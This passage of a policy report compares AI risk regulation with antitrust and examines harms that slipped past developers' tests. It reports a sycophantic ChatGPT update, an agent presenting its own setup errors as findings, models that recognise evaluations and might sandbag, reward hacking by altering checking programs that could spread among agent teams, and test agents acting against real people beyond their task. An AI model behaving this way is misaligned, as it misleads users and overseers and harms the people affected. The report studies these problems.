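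Ordinary discrimination law applies to an employer whether a manager or a computer rejects the applicant. Illinois has also passed a law specifically on discriminatory AI in hiring, and California has issued rules for automated employment decisions. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but later delayed it until at least June 2026. Fairness remains hard to measure because researchers have proposed at least 21 mathematical definitions of it, many of which conflict.

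Children also have some separate protection. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know are minors to take breaks. People injured by a product can often sue for negligence or under product liability law. They don't have to show that the harm was catastrophic, but they usually have to prove that the product caused it, which is hard when the injury developed over months of conversation.

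Federal courts blocked political deepfake laws in California and Hawaii because the laws could have restricted parody and satire, which the Constitution protects. Lawmakers in those states had recognized the harm but could not ban it as broadly as they wanted.

The largest gap Curl and Rozenshtein describe is in economic harm. Tennessee has extended performers' rights to cover AI imitations of their voices, but most states have only begun to study how automation might affect jobs. Curl and Rozenshtein think broader laws are unlikely soon. Unemployment insurance can help someone who loses a job to AI, but it does not require an AI developer to estimate how many jobs its next model might replace.

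## AI harms that fell outside the tests, 2025 and 2026

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after it did well in the company's tests. Three days later OpenAI began to withdraw the update because the model was flattering users and agreeing with them even when that could hurt them. Other AI harms also got past developers' tests in 2025 and 2026, either because nobody had defined the harm as a reason to hold back a model, because nobody had measured it, or because the evidence seemed too weak. Testers did catch some serious dangers, and courts and regulators responded to some of the harms that testers had missed.

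### OpenAI's flattering update

Developers call this kind of flattery sycophancy. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the likely cause. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, several signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor answers that agree with the user. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, each of which had looked useful by itself, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery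 in check.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests and had experienced staff and a small number of users try the model. The automated results generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the staff said it felt slightly off. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the company had no release test for it. It released the model because of the users' reactions, and later wrote that the staff had noticed "a blind spot in our other evals and metrics."

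Users' average ratings are a poor way to find harm to a small number of users. Suppose 1,000 people try an update and 600 prefer it to the old version. Ten of the 1,000 are in a mental health crisis, and the model encourages their delusions. All ten may well be among the 600 who prefer the update. Even if they all changed their minds, the share who prefer it would fall only from 60 to 59 percent.

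OpenAI's rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the company recognized it as a fault. But it did not treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for stopping a release, which was partly a gap in definition. The lack of a test for sycophancy was a gap in measurement, and it made the problem hard to prove, because staff had only their impressions to set against favorable numbers.

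OpenAI promised to fix all three by testing for sycophancy before each release, treating it as a reason to block a release, and acting on staff's impressions even when test results were good. The last promise will be the hardest to keep, because experienced testers can also be wrong and the drawbacks of delaying a release are obvious.

### Companion chatbots and minors

OpenAI learned about the flattery within days because millions of people could see it, but lawsuits over chatbots and teenagers involve harm that developed over months of private conversation. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk with artificial characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking with one of its chatbots. The company argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined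 to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the claims proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software had flagged 377 messages in his conversations with ChatGPT for self-harm content, yet the conversations continued. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If the complaint is right about the flags, OpenAI was measuring the danger but had no adequate rule for responding to it.

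OpenAI also acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A test of a few messages can easily miss this. Suppose a chatbot responds safely to 99.9 percent of a troubled teenager's messages. If the teenager sends 2,000 messages over several months and failures are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is about 86 percent. The chance would be higher if the safeguards weakened as the conversation went on.

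In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate can't show how many of them ChatGPT helped or harmed, since many people have such thoughts without using a chatbot. But OpenAI could measure part of the problem, and it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for future models.

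Legal definitions of catastrophe still exclude these deaths. California's law sets a threshold of more than 50 victims, and its single-incident rule would probably prevent officials from adding the deaths together. The families could sue under product liability law, but they had to argue that a chatbot had caused a particular death. Garcia's case ended in a settlement, so the court never decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

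### What existing tests cover

Researchers have written many tests for social harms, but the tests concentrate on a few kinds of harm. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of AI's ethical qualities from 257 academic papers. About 90 percent dealt with fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. The remaining 10 percent covered seven other principles, including dignity, autonomy and avoiding harm.

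About 57 percent of the measures assessed the model itself, 43 percent its output, and only 25 percent how people interacted with that output, with some measures counted in more than one group. Emotional dependence develops as a person interacts with a chatbot, so someone who grades single answers is likely to miss it. Rismani and colleagues also found that many measures came with little guidance on what score should lead a developer to change or withdraw a system. They searched mainly for papers published before September 2023, so they missed most of the work that followed ChatGPT's release, as well as companies' unpublished tests.

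Tests of ability can also miss differences in how well models do real work. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Epoch also gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models fully met the standard on any task.

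*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which describes an earlier round with older models, gives several reasons for such differences. Benchmarks often consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Real work also requires judgment about what matters. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it limited the length of their text so tightly that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models instead of a mistake in the setup.

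A single score can also hide a model's strengths and weaknesses. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that this earlier Astra scored 166 on Epoch's overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. But in software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would probably care more about the software engineering scores.

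Some benchmarks are also badly made. Epoch's October newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), announced reviews of eight benchmarks. The reviewers found one sound and three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four. Eight benchmarks are too few to represent the field. Epoch's work tasks also come from one small organization, so the 17-point gap might be larger or smaller in other jobs.

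These weaknesses can lead regulators to overestimate or underestimate a model's danger. A benchmark would overstate the danger if a model answered exam questions about viruses well but gave poor advice to a beginner whose experiment had failed. Two models might also have the same score, and a capability threshold based on that score would treat them alike even if one were much better at completing a long attack.

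### Tests that models may recognize

Even a well-designed test gives misleading results if a model behaves differently when it detects the test. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test on Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it, and in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be under evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports this result and warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

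A model that considers the possibility that it is being tested might behave just as well if it never thought about it. The obvious way to find out is to compare the runs in which it raised the possibility with those in which it didn't, but at 96 percent, only about 40 runs in 1,000 would be in the second group. If the model does something harmful in 1 percent of the runs in which it suspects nothing, there is about a 67 percent chance that none of those 40 would show the harm. The 40 runs might also be unusual in other ways, such as being shorter or simpler.

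This is a failure of proof, one of the three ways a harm can escape. The developer has defined the bad behavior and tests for it, but a good result no longer gives much assurance about what the model does in ordinary use. The same problem could affect tests of ability, since a model that recognized a test could sandbag, deliberately scoring below its real level. Researchers can make tests more realistic or study records of real use, but those records seldom include the rare, dangerous situations that tests are meant to create.

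### Cheating that could spread between agents

Developers usually test one model at a time, but companies increasingly run teams of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Agents in a team might copy each other's reward hacking, getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by altering the program that checks the work. An agent that rarely cheats alone might start after it sees a teammate cheat successfully, and might then cheat on new tasks too.

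An accurate cheating rate for a single agent can be a poor guide to how a team of agents will behave. Suppose a developer finds that an agent working alone cheats 1 percent of the time, and decides that this is low enough. A customer then runs a team of 50. If the agents at first act independently, the chance that at least one cheats is about 39 percent. If the other 49 see that cheat succeed and each has a 90 percent chance of copying it, about 44 of them will cheat too.

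A real team might be safer than this, because its agents may have few chances to cheat or a person may check the work. Researchers could find out by testing whole teams. Tests of single agents would not reveal the problem, much as officials who check ten banks' lending models one at a time can fail to notice that all ten reject the same borrowers.

### Harms that build up slowly

Some researchers think the largest danger would come from how society changes as people use AI, which no test of a model or a team would reveal. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose most of their influence over the future without any AI system trying to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can replace people in these roles,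 institutions will have less reason to consider what people want.

For example, suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on workers. A long general strike would ruin it, so it has a strong reason to keep workers healthy, educated and reasonably content. If taxes on AI companies replaced that revenue, the government could survive such a strike and would have more reason to listen to the companies. Kulveit and colleagues think that such losses of influence would reinforce each other. Companies that needed fewer workers could spend more on lobbying, and AI-generated media could make voters more willing to accept the result.

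One objection is that people would still have votes, property and their own AI systems to advise them. Retired people do little paid work but have a great deal of political influence in many democracies. But governments that pay pensions still depend on younger workers who expect to retire one day, so this example doesn't show what would happen if governments hardly needed workers. The argument depends on whether legal rights can last after their holders lose most of their bargaining power, and no modern economy has tested that.

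In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, one of the scholars who criticized Europe's definition of systemic risk, describes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. Most discussions assume what she calls a decisive risk, such as a sudden takeover by an extremely capable AI. She adds an accumulative risk, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse. In her main scenario, these harms are manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance that erodes trust, economic disruption and violations of rights.

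The size of this risk depends on how much these harms make each other worse. Suppose a collapse requires all five, and each has a 30 percent chance of becoming severe. If they are independent, the chance of all five is about 0.24 percent. If instead each harm that becomes severe raises the chance of the next to 60 percent, the chance of all five is about 3.9 percent, or 16 times as high. A company that assessed the five separately could estimate each one correctly and still greatly underestimate the chance of a collapse.

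The main weakness of the argument is that nobody knows the real figures. Societies often repair damage as it happens, by securing computers after an attack or passing laws after a scandal. A theory in which almost any social problem adds to an eventual collapse is also hard to disprove, and officials could use it to justify nearly any restriction.

Tests can miss slow harms in all three ways. OpenAI's framework tracks a risk only if the harm is instantaneous or irremediable, which leaves out a gradual loss of human influence unless someone can show in advance that it would be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring that loss, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy, but a change in that share would not show that people had lost influence. Long studies of the question may never be done, and so become "undone science", because no developer needs one to release a model.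 By the time the evidence was strong, people might have lost too much influence to act on it.

### What 272 experts ranked highest

The largest recent attempt to compare sudden and slow risks was *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey covered 24 risks, but experts rated the severity only of those in their own fields, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

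For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert might give 10 points to negligible, 20 to minor, 30 to substantial, 25 to severe and 15 to catastrophic. That expert would be assigning a 15 percent chance of catastrophe and an average severity of 3.15 out of 5. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. These five risks had the highest average severity if companies and governments took no further measures.

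| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or countries | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The five averages are too close for their order to mean much. More importantly, two of the five items, competition and concentration of power, are not properties of a model. A laboratory can test whether a model helps someone make a weapon, but not whether its developer is rushing to release it before a rival or whether a few companies are gaining too much power.

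The experts also estimated what the risks would be if companies and governments made practical, affordable efforts to reduce them. The chance of a catastrophe from competition fell to 7 percent. Five risks stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. The last three would mostly develop slowly, and frontier safety frameworks largely do not cover them.

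Saeri and colleagues warn that their scale may have influenced these ratings. Experts may have focused on financial losses because money is easy to count, and they may have found a catastrophic attack easier to picture than a catastrophic change in society. That would have made slow harms look less serious than the experts believed. But the scale may also have made them look more serious, because $100 billion is only about 0.1 percent of the world's yearly output. A modest rise in unemployment could cost that much, but few people would consider it as catastrophic as a million deaths.

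A separate question, which asked all the experts to name the three risks that worried them most, gives a hint of the first problem. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use, the category closest to the chatbot cases, ranked 8th of the 24 risks on this question but only 20th by severity. This may be because the scale missed something, or because experts worry more about dangers they often read about outside their own fields.

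The survey's probabilities may be too high, because the experts specialize in AI risk and those who volunteered may be more worried than their colleagues. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Experts seem to take untestable risks about as seriously as testable ones, and the survey supports that finding better than it supports any particular probability.

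### What tests, courts and regulators caught

Developers' tests have worked best on the dangers they were designed to find. OpenAI found in testing that Astra had reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks, and restricted the model before releasing it. Governments have also tested some of these abilities. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 leading AI systems, in areas including cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. It found that AI was matching or passing human experts in a growing number of fields.

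Testing can also reveal a danger that nobody was looking for. In one of AISI's cyber tests, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. It was able to resume most of the work by October 1. The test itself put people at risk, but it gave AISI a reason to fix its controls and a warning to share with others.

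Courts and regulators responded to the chatbot cases fairly quickly. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they tested for and limited harm to children. Character.AI stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026, about 15 months after Garcia sued. By comparison, British officials took about 30 years after the first factory inspector's warning to study asbestos properly.

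Unlike the asbestos workers, the families had saved conversations, a company they could name, and a public that already knew the product. A clerk whose pay falls by 2 percent because thousands of employers have started to use AI has no conversation to show a judge and no obvious company to sue.

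## How far the comparison between antitrust and AI holds

Antitrust officials and AI regulators can both act most easily on harms that are large, sudden and traceable to one company. But officials who apply the consumer welfare standard mostly look for higher prices, which are common and fairly easy to measure, while AI companies' safety frameworks concentrate on disasters that have never happened. Some antitrust remedies would therefore be harder to use for AI.

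### Earlier comparisons

Other writers have compared parts of the two fields, usually for a different purpose. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) is the closest to this report's comparison. It discusses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn the highest possible score, called a reward. If a video app's designers reward the software for the time people spend watching, it may learn to recommend videos that keep people watching but leave them worse off.

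Gilbert and colleagues repeat the criticism that the consumer welfare standard has made officials overlook structural harms. They want companies to publish "Reward Reports" explaining what each system maximizes and which alternatives the designers rejected, so that regulators could apply antitrust tests to those choices. For example, a company that used its self-driving cars to manage a whole city's traffic might have to give everyone equal access, as a railroad does. They do not describe the consumer welfare standard as a kind of reward, but the two are closely alike, because an agency that approves mergers whenever prices stay low can do well by that measure while wages fall.

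Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, applies antitrust's objection to monopolies to governments' control of regulation. He proposes that governments license several private regulators to compete for AI developers' business. He quotes Khan's article on Amazon in a footnote but doesn't discuss the consumer welfare standard. Brattle's *Antitrust in the Age of AI* (2024) discusses the standard as a way to judge competition between AI companies, not the dangers of their products.

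No one seems to have published a full comparison of how antitrust and AI risk research define, measure and prove harm, so the case for comparing them rests on separate work about each field.

### What the two fields share

Officials in both fields compare harms by converting them into a common unit. In antitrust this is usually dollars lost by buyers, while California's SB 53 and OpenAI's framework use deaths, serious injuries and dollars of damage. A common unit helps officials decide which danger to deal with first. But they can easily count a harm such as emotional dependence on a chatbot as zero because it has no obvious conversion.

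Antitrust and AI rules also both focus on harms that can be tied to a specific time. A merger closes on a particular day, and under the 1982 guidelines officials considered how prices would change over the next year or two. SB 53 counts the deaths and losses from a single incident.

Small effects are also hard to add up in both fields. If twenty mergers over a decade each cut a region's wages by 0.5 percent, wages end up about 9.5 percent lower. But officials usually judge one merger at a time, and economists would struggle to detect a 0.5 percent effect. Even in the study of hospital mergers, clear effects on wages appeared only after the mergers that raised concentration the most. Similarly, twenty AI models could each make fraud slightly cheaper than the model before.

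OpenAI partly avoids this problem by comparing its models with the tools of 2021 instead of with the previous year's model. The Justice Department's 1968 merger guidelines offered similar protection by setting a stricter rule for markets where the largest companies' combined share had been rising.

Finally, in both fields, whoever alleges a harm usually has to prove it. The government lost the American Express case before the company had to justify its conduct, and most American developers can release a model without convincing a regulator that it is safe. The International Center for Law & Economics, whose researchers doubt many antitrust claims about wages, also criticizes proposals that treat AI as inherently dangerous, arguing that such proposals give too little weight to the innovation AI could produce.

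Frontier safety frameworks are a partial exception, because a developer that publishes one agrees to do some of the testing itself. But the developer also chooses most of the dangers it tests for, whereas in antitrust the regulators write the merger guidelines.

### Computing power and market share

The closest parallel is between computing-power thresholds and the market-share presumption from the Philadelphia bank case. Both let officials act before anyone has proved that a particular model or merger will do harm.

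| | Market share | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Typical threshold | 30 percent of a market | 10²⁶ operations in California |
| Reason for using it | Fewer sellers can raise prices more easily | More computing power tends to produce a more capable model |
| Consequence | A court may block the merger unless the companies rebut the presumption | A developer must report serious incidents, and a large one must also publish a safety framework |
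| How a harmful case escapes | Officials define the market too broadly | The developer finds a more efficient training method |

The market-share presumption had more research behind it when the Supreme Court adopted it, including Joe Bain's study of profits, than the computing thresholds in American and European AI rules had. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) found "no solid evidence" for those thresholds.

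The link between the number and the danger also changes faster in AI than in antitrust. Ball points out that many early thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to further training after the main run. If the computing power needed for the same result halved each year, a model that took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train would take 7.5 × 10²⁵ a year later, which is below California's threshold.

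Thresholds can also become too broad. As computing gets cheaper, small companies' ordinary models may cross a threshold meant for the most advanced ones. Ball would regulate leading AI companies instead of individual models, and California partly does this with its revenue threshold.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A price increase is itself a harm to buyers, and economists can check afterward whether a merger caused one. ProMarket's *Consumer Welfare Is Dead* questions whether anyone can measure consumer welfare as reliably as the standard's defenders suggest. The dispute over markups supports that doubt, but shops keep records of what cereal cost before and after a merger. Nobody has comparable records of pandemics started with an AI model's help, so estimates of the expected harm from biological weapons are very uncertain.

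Ease of measurement also explains less about AI than about antitrust. Companies started with the most severe dangers and kept those they could test. If they had chosen the harms easiest to measure, their frameworks would probably have included bias. The comparison with antitrust therefore helps explain why the frameworks leave out a gradual loss of human influence, but not why they leave out bias.

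Mistakes can also be harder to correct with AI than in antitrust. Frank Easterbrook expected new competitors to limit the damage if a court wrongly allowed a harmful business practice. He was too optimistic about many monopolies, but nothing comparable would limit the damage from an engineered virus that had already spread.

Antitrust also had a common discipline, economics, and a Supreme Court whose decisions bound every lower federal court. Harvard's and Chicago's economists disagreed about large companies, but both groups thought about power mainly as control over prices. Because the Court had accepted the Chicago School's main arguments, Khan and Kanter could rewrite the merger guidelines but could not change the burden of proof.

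People who assess AI risk don't share a single discipline, and AI laws are only a few years old, so companies can widen or narrow their definitions of AI risk much more easily than antitrust officials could widen theirs. Within months of each other, for example, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite choices about whether to track persuasion as a risk in their safety frameworks.

This flexibility may not last. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that early decisions can shape a field for a long time. New York and Illinois have already copied California's definition of a catastrophe.

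### The dispute over evidence

Critics of AI policy disagree about which harms get too little attention. Some think that talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harms AI already causes. Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that terms such as "superintelligence" misdirect public concern and distort policy. Others think that officials neglect catastrophic risks because they demand evidence that can't exist until a catastrophe happens.

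Similarly, in antitrust, Hovenkamp describes the consumer welfare principle as facing two hazards at opposite ends of the ideological spectrum. When both sides oppose a definition, each may have found a different harm that it leaves out, so their opposition doesn't show that the definition is about right.

The argument about evidence intensified in 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, an earlier AI bill. In a statement that September, Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence, because a law based on a misunderstanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They wanted research on marginal risk, the danger an AI model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also wanted researchers and officials to agree in advance how governments should respond if particular evidence appeared. Governor Gavin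 Newsom vetoed the bill and said California's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science."

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that the available evidence is biased. Researchers can find openly hateful statements more easily than subtle prejudice in a model's choice of words. Companies also decide what to reveal. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.

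A good safety record can mislead people too. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded in 1986. Even if each flight had a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen about 39 percent of the time.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can justify delaying a ban, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules, including registering advanced models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these by February 2025 and the United States only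 one, a government AI institute. California has since required developers to report incidents and publish safety frameworks.

The distinction also makes computing thresholds easier to defend. Casper and colleagues agree that computing power is a poor guide to risk, but if a company that crosses a threshold only has to register its model, a mistake leads to little more than extra paperwork.

Resistance to paperwork may be stronger than expected. When the FTC proposed asking merging companies about their workers, which was a process rule, Commissioner Holyoak wanted evidence that the answers would be useful before companies had to provide them. An agency may therefore need evidence of a harm before it can require companies to provide information about it.

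Casper and colleagues also criticize the 2024 statement for not disclosing that five of its authors had ties to companies that AI laws might affect. According to a later note, several authors had unlisted affiliations. Those ties are a reason to examine the argument carefully, but they do not make it wrong.

The two groups agree on more than this exchange suggests. The 2024 statement had already said that a registry of capable models might improve transparency. In 2025 the same 17 researchers and three others urged governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure and protect outside researchers. The two groups still disagree mainly about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts a model.

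*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* takes a middle position by counting predictions, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, along with harms already observed. Justice Stevens took a similar view of OSHA's evidence in the benzene case.

### The case against acting on speculative risks

Arvind Narayanan, one of the 17 researchers, and Sayash Kapoor, who also works on AI at Princeton, trust predictions much less. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating how likely an AI catastrophe is. An insurer can use records of past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but AI forecasters have neither similar past events to draw on nor a precise model.

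Forecasters' estimates of AI risk are personal judgments that often differ by factors of ten or a hundred, and there is no record of past disasters to check them against. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a liberal government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* favors making society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm and recover from it, over restricting AI. For example, officials could screen orders for synthetic biological materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI. The paper argues that restrictions would bring only a short delay because competitors can match the most advanced models within months. It also cites the US government's past attempt to limit encryption software because criminals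 might use it. Courts and officials eventually removed those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument resembles Easterbrook's for leaving doubtful business practices alone, since both emphasize the harm a mistaken ban can do. But Easterbrook relied on competition to correct mistakes, while Narayanan and Kapoor rely on governments to build defenses that they say governments have neglected.

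The lack of past cases also makes it hard to be confident that a risk is small. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects labeling some risks "speculative" and giving them lower priority. Resilience is a weak answer to a disaster people could not recover from. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as promoting openly available models, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

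A risk can also stop being speculative quickly. A few months after Narayanan and Kapoor's second essay, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected AI to cause serious trouble for poorly defended hospitals and schools, and they accepted that short-term restrictions might help. Their case against restrictions is stronger for dangers that existing defenses can reduce than for a model that might escape human control.

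### Presumptions that companies can rebut

Antitrust has long used presumptions, and one helped the government stop the Penguin merger. But the Von's case shows that judges can also apply them to mergers that look fairly harmless. ITIF (2026), which opposes the EU's stricter rules for large digital platforms, says that such presumptions reduce the risk of too little enforcement but produce more false positives.

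An AI regulator would face the same trade-off. Suppose 100 models reach a capability threshold and five of them would cause serious harm. If officials have to prove that a model is dangerous, they might stop two of the five and wrongly delay one harmless model. If models are presumed dangerous until developers prove them safe, officials might stop four of the five but wrongly delay ten harmless models. The presumption would then stop two more dangerous models and delay nine more harmless ones. If delaying a harmless model costs $100 million, the presumption is worthwhile when the average dangerous model would do more than $450 million of damage.

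Someone also has to choose the threshold and decide what counts as a convincing rebuttal. The case for a presumption is strongest when the harm is severe and hard to reverse. For a smaller danger, officials could require more testing instead of delaying the release.

Ball would use a presumption to protect developers instead. A company that met a private regulator's standards would be immune from most lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused its models. In a milder version, courts would presume the company had taken reasonable care, and the person suing would have to prove otherwise. Either version would give companies more certainty, but with fewer lawsuits, courts would have fewer chances to learn about harms the private regulators had missed.

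### Studies of past decisions

Studies of completed mergers have shown officials where they were probably too lenient, but such studies take a long time. Ashenfelter and Hosken's study of five mergers from the late 1990s was published in 2010. A similar delay would make a study of an AI release nearly useless for decisions about the next model.

OpenAI was much faster, publishing its review of the flattering update within weeks. But Microsoft's silence about Bing shows that companies may not publish such studies when the choice is left to them. A law could require developers to compare the risks they predicted before a release with what happened afterward. Outside researchers would need access to company records, and officials would have to decide which findings were too dangerous to publish.

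These studies have their own weaknesses. Reviewers who know that a release went badly may exaggerate how obvious the warning signs were. Reviewers also can't observe what would have happened if a company had held a model back, just as nobody can observe how Instagram would have developed as an independent company. And they can't study a type of catastrophe that has never occurred, though they can study near misses, such as the unauthorized actions that AI agents took during the AI Security Institute's tests.

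### Research on harms that nobody measures

Research has sometimes widened the range of harms regulators could act on. Surveys of lead in Americans' blood helped the EPA justify a much stricter limit on leaded gasoline, and the 2023 merger guidelines followed several years of new studies of employers' power over wages. But antitrust officials made little use of Medicare's payroll figures, so funding research is not enough unless an agency also has a duty to use the results.

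Narayanan and Kapoor want more research on how criminals actually use AI. They warn that the AI Incident Database, which relies on news reports, can miss harms that journalists don't notice. Emotional dependence and lower wages would also be worth studying, since release tests rarely measure either.

Whoever funds the research has a lot of influence over which harms it finds. Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023. Public funding would reduce companies' influence but give officials more discretion over what researchers study. Some findings would also be wrong. If researchers tested for 100 harms that did not exist, using a method with a 5 percent false-positive rate, they would report about five of them.

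Companies can also delay a rule by calling for more research. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later turned against the company's campaign, called a demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay." Even supporters of collecting evidence don't think it is sufficient. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) describes transparency laws, chip export controls, and data on AI's effects on jobs as "not enough," though they had seemed to be all that was politically possible.

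### Several regulators with different remits

If one agency's definition excludes a harm, another agency may be able to act on it. For example, a labor department could study AI's effect on wages, a health regulator could address dependence on chatbots, and a security institute could test whether AI systems help people make weapons, each using its own measure of harm.

Antitrust shows that leaving a harm to another agency works only if that agency has the necessary powers. European data protection law gave Germany's competition authority a way to act against Facebook, while the FTC had no comparable privacy law in the Google case.

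Having several regulators also increases the number of false alarms. If three agencies each wrongly blocked 10 percent of harmless models, and their mistakes were independent, together they would block about 27 percent of them. Lawmakers could reduce wrongful blocks by letting most agencies require a specific correction but not stop a release.

Ball's proposal differs because his private regulators could all have the same remit, and developers would choose between them. Competition might produce cheaper and better tests, but developers might also prefer the most lenient regulator. To discourage this, the government could revoke a negligent regulator's license, and all its clients would lose their legal protection. That threat may not be very credible, because officials might hesitate to revoke the license of a regulator that covered most of the industry.

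Separate agencies would still miss some dangers. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) argues that AI risks "emerge from interactions among capabilities, institutions, and infrastructure." In the example of the ten banks whose models reject the same people, a banking regulator may find each bank sound while a civil rights agency waits for a complaint about one of them. Agencies with overlapping duties would have to cooperate, as the EU Court of Justice required in the Facebook case.
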